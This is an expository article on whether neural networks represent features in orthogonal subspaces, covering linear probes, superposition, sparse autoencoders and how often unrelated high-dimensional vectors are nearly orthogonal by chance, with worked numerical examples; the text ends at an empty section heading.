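# Do neural networks represent features in orthogonal subspaces? The evidence and the problem of chance orthogonality

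## Features, directions and subspaces

Each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers as the network turns an input into an output. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to work out what networks compute internally, treat each list as a point in a space with one dimension per number, and look for properties of the input in the geometry of that space. Many of them suspect that the space splits into perpendicular parts, each carrying one property or one family of related properties. For example, one part might carry the language of a text and another its tense. Researchers haven't settled whether trained networks have this structure. "Perpendicular parts" can mean several different things, and in a space of hundreds of dimensions, unrelated directions are almost perpendicular by chance.

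### Activations, features and probes

The list of numbers that a layer produces for one input is an *activation vector*. In a transformer, the design behind today's large language models, the activation vector of most interest is the *residual stream*, a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer reads the stream through a linear map, and what it adds stays there unless a later layer deletes it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, whereas one attention head (a component that moves information from one token to another) often works with 64 or 128. Two heads can therefore write into separate parts of the stream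 and never interact. Researchers look for directions in the stream rather than at individual coordinates, which have no special meaning because one could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get the same outputs.

We compare directions using the *dot product*, which multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the results. For example, (2, 1) · (3, −1) = 6 − 1 = 5. *Cosine similarity* is the dot product of two vectors after scaling each to length one. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, −1 when they point in opposite directions, and 0 when they are perpendicular, or *orthogonal*.

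A *feature* is a property of the input, such as "the text is French", whose value the network represents. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, treat feature number i as a function that assigns each text a value zᵢ. Under the *linear representation hypothesis*, the activation vector f is a weighted sum:

f = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Here aᵢ is the feature's *representation vector*, the direction the feature adds to the activation vector when it is present. Reading the feature back out takes a second object, a *probe vector* bᵢ, chosen so that the dot product bᵢ · f comes out close to zᵢ. To get one in practice, as *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes, researchers record a layer's activation vectors for many inputs and train a linear classifier to predict the property. Putting the sum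 into the dot product shows what can go wrong:

bᵢ · f = zᵢ(bᵢ · aᵢ) + the sum, over every other feature j, of zⱼ(bᵢ · aⱼ)

A good probe bᵢ makes bᵢ · aᵢ equal to one and keeps bᵢ · aⱼ small for every other feature j. If bᵢ · aⱼ is large, feature j contributes to the measurement of feature i. Garg and colleagues call this *interference*.

We can add numbers to their illustration, which has two features, "cat" and "happy". Let "cat" have the representation vector (1, 0) and "happy" the representation vector (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. A text about a happy cat has the activation vector (2, 1). Suppose the probe for "cat" is (1, −1) and the probe for "happy" is (0, 1). The readings are 2 − 1 = 1 and 0 + 1 = 1, both correct. Each probe is orthogonal to the *other* feature's representation vector, which is enough for perfect reading even though the two representation vectors are far from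 orthogonal.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are linear directions, from a weak version, that some are. One counterexample to the strong version is that some language models place the days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions. The weak version has plenty of support, but whether a feature appears linear depends on how one defines it. In a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for "black piece" against "white piece" reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99%.

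Angles also depend on the choice of inner product, a rule for multiplying two vectors into a number, such as the dot product. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that none of the hypothesis's usual formulations needs an inner product, whereas every statement about angles does. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal under the dot product, but doubling their first coordinates gives (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Some parts of a transformer allow such a change without affecting the model's output. Attention heads compare "query" vectors with "key" vectors by dot product, so one can stretch the queries along one coordinate and shrink the keys along the same coordinate to compensate. The angle between two query directions can therefore change while the output stays exactly the same. This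 particular change does not affect the residual stream.

### Subspaces and projection

A *subspace* is the set of all vectors formed by adding multiples of a few chosen directions. One direction gives a line, and two give a plane. Its *orthogonal complement* is the set of all vectors perpendicular to it. In d dimensions, a subspace of dimension k has a complement of dimension d − k. *Projection* onto a subspace keeps the part of a vector that lies in the subspace and drops the rest. If u₁ to uₖ are mutually orthogonal vectors of length one that span the subspace, the projection of f is (u₁ · f)u₁ + … + (uₖ · f)uₖ. Subtracting this from f gives the projection onto the complement.

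Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, use a three-dimensional picture with three features in the horizontal plane and two on the vertical line. Suppose the three are languages, spaced 120 degrees apart, and the two are tenses:

| Feature | Representation vector |
|---|---|
| English | (1, 0, 0) |
| French | (−0.5, 0.87, 0) |
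| German | (−0.5, −0.87, 0) |
| Past | (0, 0, 1) |
| Present | (0, 0, −1) |

A French text in the past tense, with strength 2 for French and 1.5 for past, has the activation vector (−1, 1.73, 1.5). Projecting it onto the plane gives (−1, 1.73, 0), which depends only on the language. Projecting it onto the vertical line, the plane's orthogonal complement, gives (0, 0, 1.5), which depends only on the tense.

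Inside the plane, the languages overlap. The dot products of the activation vector with the language directions are −1 for English, 2 for French and −1 for German, so French interferes with the other two. This does little harm, because a text is normally in one language at a time and the largest dot product identifies it. Huang and Hahn call such features mutually exclusive and think they are common. For example, if the subject of a sentence is "Alice", it cannot be "Bob".

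The same space can also be split into the plane of the first and third coordinates and the line of the second, but this split does not separate language from tense. French and German have the same first coordinate, so they are indistinguishable in the new plane, which also mixes the remaining language information with tense. Both splits are exactly orthogonal, so orthogonality alone is not evidence that either subspace represents anything in particular.

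### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The example fits five features into three dimensions. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called *superposition*. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that it arises in small trained networks when few features are active at once. They hypothesize that features in real networks have almost-orthogonal directions, so that each active feature looks like faint activity in others, and that the benefit of storing more features outweighs this noise.

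If superposition is common, features can't be read off individual coordinates. The usual tool for finding them is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network trained to approximate activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard form. An encoder multiplies the activation vector by a matrix, adds an offset, and sets low values to zero, so most of the resulting coefficients are zero. A decoder multiplies each coefficient by its own direction and adds the results. Training minimises the squared error of this reconstruction plus a penalty on the number of nonzero coefficients. The release's dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models contain from about 16,000 to a million directions, with targets of 10 to 150 in use at a time. For the older GPT-2, the SAEs in *Language Models Have Interpretable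 Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) have about 32,000 directions in a space of 768 dimensions. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a suite of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen3 models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*.

McDougall and colleagues call the directions an SAE learns "latents" to distinguish them from the features that the model itself may use, a distinction that matters for any claim about angles. An SAE also has two vectors for each latent, an encoder vector that acts as a probe vector and a decoder vector that acts as a representation vector. Garg and colleagues attribute some of the confusion over which is the "true" feature direction to the assumption that there must be only one.

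### Four claims about separation

With these terms one can pull apart four claims that discussions of orthogonality often run together.

1. **Exact orthogonality.** The representation vectors of any two features have a dot product of zero. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) describes this as a commonly assumed setting, in which the activations form a regular grid with one axis per concept.
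2. **Near orthogonality.** The cosine similarities are small, though they need not be zero. This is the picture behind superposition.
3. **Group orthogonality.** Features fall into groups. Representation vectors may overlap inside a group, and are orthogonal between groups. Huang and Hahn look for this structure, and Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, propose a form of it with one subspace for each independent part of the process that generates the data.
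4. **Independent change.** One can change one feature and leave the other features, and their effects on the output, as they were.

Exactly orthogonal features are also nearly orthogonal, but nearly orthogonal features cannot all be exactly orthogonal if they outnumber the dimensions. A space of 768 dimensions has room for at most 768 exactly orthogonal directions. It can fit 769 nearly orthogonal ones if they point from the center to the corners of a regular simplex (the many-dimensional relative of the triangle and the tetrahedron), which gives every pair a cosine similarity of −1/768.

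Nearly orthogonal features need not form orthogonal groups. Each of the same 769 directions overlaps with every other by the same small amount, so they can't be divided into two orthogonal groups. Conversely, the two groups in the language and tense example are exactly orthogonal, but the features within each group are far from orthogonal, since French and German have a cosine similarity of −0.5, and past and present have one of −1. If all the features are exactly orthogonal, any way of grouping them gives orthogonal groups, so orthogonality between two groups is evidence for that particular grouping only if the features inside each group overlap.

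Group orthogonality does not guarantee independent change, because later layers can combine what an earlier layer keeps apart. Suppose a later unit promotes French past-tense endings. It adds the French and past readings, subtracts 3, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For the French text above, it outputs 2 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.5. If only the tense is changed from past to present, the sum is 2 − 1.5 − 3 = −2.5, so the unit outputs 0. The edit changes the effect of "French" on the output without changing anything in the language subspace. A sensible network should behave this way. The result is the same if a single French direction replaces the language plane, making the two features exactly orthogonal.

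Independent change does not require orthogonality either. In the cat example, adding (1, 0) to any activation vector raises the "cat" reading by one and leaves the "happy" reading unchanged, even though the two directions are 45 degrees apart. This contradicts a common description. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists as one property that feature directions are orthogonal, "so changing one leaves the others untouched", and adds that only a dot product of zero permits independent change. That is right for readings if the same vector is used both to write and to read a feature. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) is more careful: orthogonality guarantees no cross-talk when a direction is read by an inner product, and "independence" here should mean only that.

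"Independent" can also describe the concepts themselves. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) calls two concepts *causally separable* if intervening on one does not affect the distribution of the other. For example, translating a sentence into French need not change the sex of the person it describes. Toxicity and negative sentiment are harder to separate because toxic text is usually negative. Whether a network gives causally separable concepts orthogonal directions is an empirical question.

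### What depends on separation

Editing depends on it most directly. The happy cat from before is at (2, 1), and there is more than one way to remove "cat" from it. Subtracting that feature's own contribution, (1, 0), gives (1, 1), where "cat" reads 0 and "happy" still reads 1. Projecting out the whole "cat" direction, another common method, gives (0, 1), where "cat" reads −1 because the projection has also removed the part of "happy" that lay along that direction. Adding the *probe* vector, (1, −1), to strengthen "cat" gives (3, 0), where "happy" reads 0. If the representation vectors were orthogonal, had length one and each served as its own probe, all three methods would change only "cat", and by the intended amount.

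Small overlaps can matter too. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, model a network as a linear sum of features and bound the average error that an edit causes. Part of the bound grows with the square of the edit's size times the sum of the squared overlaps with every other feature, so many slight overlaps can raise it as much as a few large ones. They also fine-tuned an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with a penalty on overlap. Overlap was highest with no penalty, so they infer that features do not become orthogonal on their own. The result supports this inference for SAE latents, which have to overlap because they far outnumber the dimensions, but it is weaker evidence about the model's own features.

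Monitoring requires fewer pairs of features to be orthogonal. Google DeepMind uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in its user-facing Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tests several kinds of probe, the simplest of which takes the dot product of each token's activation with a single vector and averages the results over the prompt. Harmful requests in this setting closely resemble legitimate defensive security work, so a linear probe's vector has to be nearly orthogonal to the vectors that represent ordinary security and coding topics. Those topic vectors can overlap with one another to any degree.

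Explaining a network takes more than separating its features into orthogonal subspaces. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as breaking a network into parts and studying them in isolation, and reports that the obvious parts, single neurons and attention heads, tend to respond to several unrelated things. Orthogonal subspaces are an attractive replacement, but a researcher who studied the language plane by itself would never find out why the French past-tense unit switches off, however cleanly the plane separated from the tense line.

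## How orthogonal unrelated vectors are

An angle near 90 degrees is evidence of separation only if unrelated directions rarely form such an angle. The number of dimensions is the main factor in how often they do.

### Two random directions

Suppose u and v are unit vectors, each equally likely to point in any direction in d dimensions. Kopteva (2026), in *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, derives the typical size of their cosine similarity from symmetry alone. No direction is special, so we can rotate the space until u is (1, 0, …, 0), which makes the cosine equal to the first coordinate of v. The squares of v's d coordinates add up to one and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. Since positive and negative values are also equally likely, the cosine has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d.

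The exact distribution comes from slicing the sphere. The vectors v whose cosine with u is z form a ring around u, like a line of latitude around a pole. The ring has d − 2 dimensions and radius √(1 − z²), so its size is proportional to (1 − z²)^((d−2)/2). A thin band of such rings is wider where the sphere slopes away, by a factor of 1/√(1 − z²). Multiplying the two gives the density:

p(z) ∝ (1 − z²)^((d−3)/2), for z between −1 and 1

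In three dimensions the exponent is zero, so every cosine is equally likely. At d = 768 the exponent is 382.5, and the density at a cosine of 0.1 is 2% of the density at 0. The distribution is then almost exactly normal with variance 1/d, as Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) note in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* when setting a baseline for their measurements.

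| Dimensions | Standard deviation of the cosine | 95% of cosines lie within | 95% of angles lie between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.577 | ±0.95 | 18° and 162° |
| 768 | 0.036 | ±0.071 | 85.9° and 94.1° |
| 2,048 | 0.022 | ±0.043 | 87.5° and 92.5° |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | ±0.031 | 88.2° and 91.8° |

The 1/√d scaling also holds when the directions aren't perfectly uniform. Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, gets it for any vectors with independent coordinates of mean zero and equal variance, plus a mild condition on extreme values. The dot product is a sum of d terms with random signs, which mostly cancel and leave a total of order √d, while the product of the two lengths grows in proportion to d.

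Suppose a researcher finds a cosine of 0.02 between the directions for "French" and "past tense" in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The angle between them is 88.9 degrees, but about four-fifths of random pairs are even closer to 90 degrees. About one random pair in twenty would have a cosine within 0.001 of zero. The cosine of a single pair can therefore be good evidence that two directions are related, but it provides very little evidence about whether the network keeps them apart.

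Many pairs are more informative than one. The squared cosine between random vectors in d dimensions averages 1/d, and a sample of n pairs estimates that average with a relative error of about √(2/n). Twenty directions make 190 pairs, so the error is about 10%. If their average squared cosine were half of 1/d, something other than chance would have to be making them closer to orthogonal.

### Two random subspaces

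Claims about groups of features compare subspaces, and *Blade Products and the Angle Bivector of Subspaces* (2019) explains why this takes a list of *principal angles* rather than one number. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only vectors perpendicular to the ones already used, until the smaller subspace has no dimensions left. Two subspaces are orthogonal only if all the principal angles are 90 degrees. Two adjoining walls of a room are perpendicular in the everyday sense but not orthogonal as subspaces, because they share the line of the corner and so have principal angles of 0 and 90 degrees.

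Suppose the columns of matrix A are perpendicular unit vectors that span one subspace, and the columns of B are perpendicular unit vectors that span the other. The cosines of the principal angles are then the singular values of AᵀB, the factors by which that matrix stretches space along its main directions.

The chance baseline follows from the result for single vectors. If both subspaces have k dimensions, AᵀB has k² entries, each the cosine between a column of A and a column of B. For random subspaces, each squared entry averages 1/d, so their sum averages k²/d. This sum equals the sum of the squared singular values of AᵀB, which are the squared cosines of the k principal angles. The mean squared cosine of the principal angles is therefore k/d on average.

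For k = 16 and d = 4,096, the mean squared cosine, k/d, is 0.004, the square of 0.0625, so a typical principal angle is about 86 degrees. A researcher would worry about the smallest angle. *Principal angles between random subspaces and polynomials in two free projections* (Aubrun, 2021) derives the limiting distribution as the dimensions grow in proportion. For two subspaces of equal size, the squared cosines range from 0 to 4(k/d)(1 − k/d). The upper limit here is 0.0156, so the largest cosine is 0.125 and the smallest angle is about 83 degrees.

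At finite size, the largest cosine is usually slightly below that edge. *Multivariate analysis and Jacobi ensembles* (Johnstone, 2008) gives an approximation for the largest squared cosine that works at moderate sizes. By this approximation, the typical largest cosine in this case is 0.115, and it lies between 0.105 and 0.129 for nine out of ten random pairs of subspaces.

The cosine between single unrelated vectors in the same space has a spread of only 0.016. The largest principal cosine between two unrelated subspaces is about eight times as big because it comes from the best match among all the directions in both. Someone who judged it by the single-vector spread would wrongly conclude that the subspaces are strongly aligned.

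Near-orthogonality is much stronger evidence when the subspaces are large. By Aubrun's formula, two random 100-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space have a smallest principal angle of about 48 degrees. If each subspace has half the dimensions of the full space, the principal angles spread evenly from 0 to 90 degrees. A smallest angle of 83 degrees would therefore be remarkable for two 100-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space, but it is expected by chance for two 16-dimensional subspaces in a wide model.

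### When activations vary in few directions

So far we have assumed that every direction is equally likely, but activation vectors vary much more along some directions than others. The eigenvectors of their covariance matrix are perpendicular directions, and the activations' components along them are uncorrelated. Each eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance along the corresponding eigenvector.

Draw two independent vectors x and y with mean zero and these variances, and write them in coordinates along the eigenvectors. Their dot product is the sum of the terms xᵢyᵢ. Each term has mean zero and variance λᵢ², so the average squared dot product is Σλᵢ². The squared length of each vector averages Σλᵢ. If the lengths don't vary much, the mean squared cosine is about

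Σλᵢ² / (Σλᵢ)² = 1/PR, where PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

PR is the *participation ratio*, a common measure of *effective dimension*. *Trainability Beyond Linearity in Variational Quantum Objectives* (2026), a paper on quantum computing, derives the same formula and recommends replacing d with PR when variation is uneven. The approximation is good when PR is much larger than one.

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes the participation ratio (PR) as a softer version of a matrix's rank. If n eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, PR is n. If one of the n shrinks, PR falls to somewhere between n − 1 and n. With an effective dimension of 50, the spread of chance cosines is 1/√50, or about 0.14, however many coordinates the vectors have. That corresponds to about 8 degrees on either side of 90. A single dominant direction can greatly reduce the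 effective dimension. If 767 directions have equal variance and one has 100 times as much, the effective dimension is 70.

Participation ratios can be even lower in trained transformers. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained 12-layer models with a 768-dimensional residual stream and found participation ratios of about 10 in the middle layers, rising to 70 or more in the last layer. These ratios correspond to chance spreads of 0.32 and 0.12, compared with 0.036 for the full 768 dimensions. In those middle layers, a cosine of 0.3 between two unrelated difference vectors would be unremarkable.

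Unrelated vectors may not get much closer to orthogonal in wider models. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) tracks two prompt-related subspaces in eighteen models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and reports that the subspaces' participation ratios do not rise with the width of the residual stream. If that holds for activations generally, 1/√d becomes a worse estimate of the typical overlap between unrelated vectors as models get wider.

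Small samples also make the measured participation ratio too low. With n samples, the measured value satisfies roughly 1/PR(measured) = 1/PR + 1/n. For 256 samples from a distribution with 64 equal variances, this gives 51, the same figure that *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) reports. The low estimate makes the chance baseline too wide, so a real alignment can be mistaken for chance. The error is largest when the true participation ratio is large, and is negligible for a ratio of ten measured on thousands of tokens.

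A difference between two activations roughly follows the activation covariance, but a probe vector or an SAE's decoder vector may not. If one of the two directions being compared is equally likely to point anywhere, the spread of their cosine similarity returns to 1/√d, whatever the other direction is. Whitening makes all the eigenvalues of the covariance equal, so it has this effect on both directions at once. A baseline therefore has to match how the researcher obtained the directions.

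### A shared mean

Activations usually have a mean vector μ that is far from zero, and this pushes all their cosines up. Two activations with nothing else in common have a dot product of about |μ|², and each has a squared length of about |μ|² + Σλᵢ. Their cosine is therefore about

|μ|² / (|μ|² + Σλᵢ)

Adding dimensions does not shrink this number if the mean and the variance grow together. For example, in one of the distributions that Lopez Fune simulates, every coordinate is a random count with mean 3 and variance 3. Two independent vectors drawn from it have a cosine of about 9/(9 + 3) = 0.75.

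Subtracting the mean removes the problem. Kopteva studied averaged text embeddings from a social platform for AI agents and found that most of the similarity between neighbouring observations disappeared once she subtracted the overall mean. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) also centres its embeddings before computing the participation ratio, because otherwise the mean direction dominates the eigenvalues.

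But subtracting the mean can itself create angles between vectors. Centred vectors add up to zero. If n of them have equal length, expanding the squared length of their sum shows that their average pairwise cosine must be −1/(n − 1). For three vectors, every pair is 120 degrees apart. Kopteva's data showed this pattern among posts of three different ages, and she concluded that it came from the centring and was not evidence about the posts.

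Subtracting a common baseline has the opposite effect. Let a, b and c be three unrelated average activations, already centred and of equal length, where c is the neutral condition. The differences a − c and b − c have a dot product of about |c|², and each has a squared length of about 2|c|². Their cosine is therefore about 0.5, so two unrelated features appear to be about 60 degrees apart.

### Noise in the estimated directions

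Estimation errors make directions look more orthogonal than they are. A researcher might estimate the direction for "French" by subtracting the average activation on English texts from the average on French ones. With a limited number of texts, the result is the true vector plus an error. In a high-dimensional space, that error is almost orthogonal to the true vector and to the error in any independent estimate. It therefore makes the estimated vector longer but hardly changes its dot product with another estimate, so the cosine between them shrinks.

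Let r be the share of an estimate's squared length that comes from the true vector. For two estimates with independent errors:

measured cosine ≈ true cosine × √(r₁r₂)

Suppose the true cosine is 0.6, an angle of 53 degrees, and noise makes up three quarters of each estimate's squared length. Then r₁ and r₂ are both 1/4, and the measured cosine is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, an angle of 81 degrees, so two strongly overlapping vectors look nearly orthogonal.

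Such noisy estimates are common. Huang and colleagues compared passages written by people with versions written by a language model, and took the difference between the two embeddings of each passage. In one dataset, single differences had an average cosine of 0.15 with the overall mean difference, and one passage scored −0.22. If we count all variation around the mean as noise, the signal makes up about 0.15², or 2%, of the squared length of a single difference. Averaging over n passages divides the noise variance by n, so it would take about 400 passages to raise the signal's share to 90%. Some of the variation is probably real, since a model does not rewrite every passage in the same way, but it still lowers the cosine.

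The *split-half correction* estimates r without knowing the true direction. Divide the texts at random into two halves and estimate the direction from each. Both estimates contain the same true vector, so their cosine, h, is the signal share of an estimate based on half the data. Combining the halves cuts the noise in two, which gives the full estimate a signal share of

r = 2h / (1 + h)

In the example, an estimate from half the texts has six parts noise to one part signal, so the estimates from the two halves have a cosine of 1/7, or 0.14. The formula then gives r = 0.25. If the second direction has the same r, dividing the measured cosine of 0.15 by √(0.25 × 0.25) recovers the true value of 0.6. Charles Spearman introduced this kind of correction in 1904 for correlations between psychological measurements.

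The correction assumes the errors in the two directions are independent, which fails if both estimates use the same texts. The correction also magnifies chance fluctuations along with the signal. If the noise spreads evenly over 4,096 dimensions, the corrected cosine in the example is 0.6 with a standard error of about 0.06. With an effective dimension of 50, the standard error is about 0.55, which makes the corrected value nearly useless.

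Noise can also hide exact orthogonality. If the features are truly orthogonal and noise spreads evenly over d dimensions, the squared measured cosines average (1 − r²)/d, compared with 1/d for features that point in random directions. With r = 0.25, the two averages differ by only 6%, and telling them apart with reasonable confidence would take about 2,000 pairs. Estimating each direction more accurately helps more than adding pairs. At r = 0.9, the average for orthogonal features is less than a fifth of the average for random ones, so a few dozen pairs would be enough.

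### How many nearly orthogonal directions fit

The simplex described earlier fits one extra direction into 768 dimensions by allowing slight overlaps. To see how many directions fit in d dimensions if we allow cosines up to some tolerance t, positive or negative, it is enough to pick directions at random. A random pair exceeds the tolerance with probability at most 2e^(−dt²/2). Among n directions there are fewer than n²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair exceeds it is below n²e^(−dt²/2). This is at most one as long as n is no larger than

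e^(dt²/4)

so some set of that many directions must satisfy the tolerance. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, prove a slightly different bound on the pairs that leads to the same exponential growth.

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984 gives another way to derive this result. It states that n points can be mapped into a space whose dimension is proportional to (log n)/t² while nearly preserving every distance between them. Applying such a map to n perpendicular axes produces n nearly perpendicular vectors.

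For a fixed tolerance, doubling the dimension squares the guaranteed number of nearly orthogonal directions. With t = 0.1, the formula gives about 28,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions and about 780 million in 8,192. In 768 dimensions it gives only six, far fewer than the 768 exactly orthogonal directions available. Raising the tolerance to 0.2 increases that six to about 2,200. These are lower bounds, and deliberately arranged directions can exceed them, but the exponential formula guarantees few directions in a small model with a strict tolerance.

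We can also fix the number of directions and estimate the angle between the closest pair. For n random directions in d dimensions, the squared cosine of that angle is roughly 4(ln n)/d, and Cai and colleagues work out the corrections. With these corrections, the largest cosine for 32,000 directions in 768 dimensions, the size of the GPT-2 dictionaries mentioned earlier, is about 0.21, or 78 degrees. If the closest pair in a learned dictionary of this size is 78 degrees apart, its directions are therefore no better separated than random ones.

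For wide networks, the packing result removes one objection to superposition, that there is not enough room. It also means that training doesn't need to push features toward near orthogonality, since random directions are already nearly orthogonal. But the result doesn't show that any network stores so many features, or that its features spread over all the available dimensions. If they used only 50 dimensions, the result would guarantee fewer than two directions at t = 0.2.

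The result also limits the overlap of each pair separately, but reading a feature picks up interference from every other active feature at once. If s unrelated features with random directions in d dimensions are active at equal strength, their combined interference has a standard deviation of about √(s/d) times the strength of one feature. For 100 active features, this is 0.16 in 4,096 dimensions and 0.36 in 768. If the overlaps have the same sign, the interference is worse, and ten active features with cosines of 0.1 can produce a false reading as strong as a real one.

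## What reading features separately requires

Interference between active features is the basis of the main argument for expecting orthogonal directions in trained networks. The argument has four steps:

1. Later layers read a feature by taking a dot product with the activation vector.
2. If two representation vectors overlap, reading one feature picks up the other.
3. Training penalises the resulting errors.
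4. Training therefore pushes representation vectors apart until they are orthogonal, or nearly so.

The step from overlap to interference turns out to be the weakest, but the others need qualifying too.

### Dot products and what follows them

Most components of a transformer begin by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, which takes the dot product of the stream with each row. Elhage and colleagues argue that linear directions are the natural format for features, since a neuron in the next layer can pick one out in a single step. But what the neuron can read also depends on the nonlinear function it applies next, often a *ReLU*, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

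*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two features in a single dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the two point in opposite directions, so the activation is f = z₁ − z₂. ReLU(f) gives z₁ and ReLU(−f) gives z₂, and both readings are correct unless both features are present and cancel. If p is 1%, that happens once in 10,000 inputs. Two features with a cosine of −1, as far from orthogonal as possible, can therefore be read almost perfectly with a ReLU. A linear readout, by contrast, explains at most half the variance of either feature, however rare the two are.

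### The toy model of 2022

Elhage and colleagues' toy model shows when training produces such arrangements. It stores m features in d dimensions as the weighted sum f defined earlier, and reads feature i back as

ẑᵢ = ReLU(aᵢ · f + cᵢ)

where cᵢ is a learned offset. Each zᵢ is zero with probability S, the *sparsity*, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average of

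I₁(z₁ − ẑ₁)² + … + Iₘ(zₘ − ẑₘ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The same vector aᵢ writes the feature and reads it, so any overlap between two features causes interference by construction.

Storing another feature lowers this loss by removing the error of leaving the feature out, but raises it by adding interference if there is no free dimension. Without the ReLU, the model is linear, and storing more than d features never lowers the loss overall. The linear model keeps the d most important features, makes them orthogonal and drops the rest, however sparse the features are.

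With the ReLU, the result depends on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 20 features and five dimensions. When features were always active, the networks again kept the five most important ones and made them orthogonal. As the features became sparser, the networks stored more of them by letting them overlap, starting with the less important ones. When features are sparse, several are less likely to interfere at once. If only one feature is active, the ReLU also removes all negative interference, and a negative offset can remove small positive interference.

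For the pair of opposite features at p = 1%, dropping one feature gives an average squared error of about 0.01, while storing both gives 2p², or 0.0002. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) extends this result to many independent, rarely active features. Adding a feature opposite an existing one in a fully orthogonal arrangement always lowers the loss, because the gain is of order 1/m and the added interference is only of order 1/m². Minimising error in this setting therefore leads away from full orthogonality.

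Some important features still had a dimension to themselves, and orthogonality also appeared between groups of features. When Elhage and colleagues gave 400 features equal importance and sparsity in 30 dimensions, the features formed small shapes, such as opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. Many of these shapes occupied mutually orthogonal subspaces, which prevents interference between them. This is group orthogonality on a small scale, but the features were independent and interchangeable, so the groups did not correspond to any structure in the data. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat shapes were partly a quirk of the model, and Shi and colleagues report that a similar model with a different loss tends to produce one large block of overlapping features.

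The other form depended on which features occur together. One network had two sets of features, and the features in each set were always active together. Features in the same set were nearly orthogonal to each other, although the network as a whole was in superposition. Features that never occurred together tended to overlap, with negative dot products where possible. If language models behave this way, the features for "French" and "past tense" should be closer to orthogonal than those for "French" and "German".

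### Overlap that training rewards

The toy model tends to keep co-occurring features orthogonal, but not when it has too few dimensions. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the same kind of network on real word statistics. Its features were the 10,000 most frequent words in a text corpus, excluding words such as "the" and "of". Each feature had the value 1 if its word appeared in a passage. The twelve months formed a circle, and no two of them were orthogonal, yet a linear decoder explained 98% of their variance.

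Overlap can even improve a reading. "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, so when "December" raises the reading of "Christmas", the increase is usually correct. In 81% of the test passages containing "Beatles", the network reconstructed that word better with its context than without it. The benefit depends on words appearing in their usual combinations. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, notes that reading an unusual combination, such as "Christmas in July", cannot rely on familiar co-occurrence.

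The angle between two features does not by itself determine whether their overlap does harm, so *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) distinguishes the interference that the angles make possible from the interference that occurs. Its measure weights the overlap of two features by the average product of their values, and therefore depends on how often they are active together and how strongly.

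Weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of squared weights, also affects overlap. For a ReLU to filter out interference, each stored feature needs a representation vector of length about one, so the squared weights for m features add up to about m. If the data vary mainly along d directions, the network can instead project onto those directions, for a sum of only d. Prieto and colleagues found that weight decay made related words cluster together, as this reasoning predicts. Independent features have no such shared directions. For these, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, found that weight decay reduced superposition because the network dropped rare features.

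Liu and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence that training does spread directions apart. In their toy models, frequent features ended up nearly orthogonal and rare ones overlapped more. The average squared overlap among the frequent features was close to the smallest value that geometry allows. For m unit vectors in d dimensions, that minimum is

(m − d) / (d(m − 1))

They then examined the output matrices of four families of language models, which have one row for each token in the vocabulary. The average squared cosine between rows was roughly 1/d. This is less informative than the toy result, because 1/d is also the average for random vectors. With 50,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, the lowest possible average is only 8% below that.

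When features greatly outnumber dimensions, training cannot push the average squared overlap much below the chance level, but it can determine which features overlap with which.

### Avoiding interference without orthogonal features

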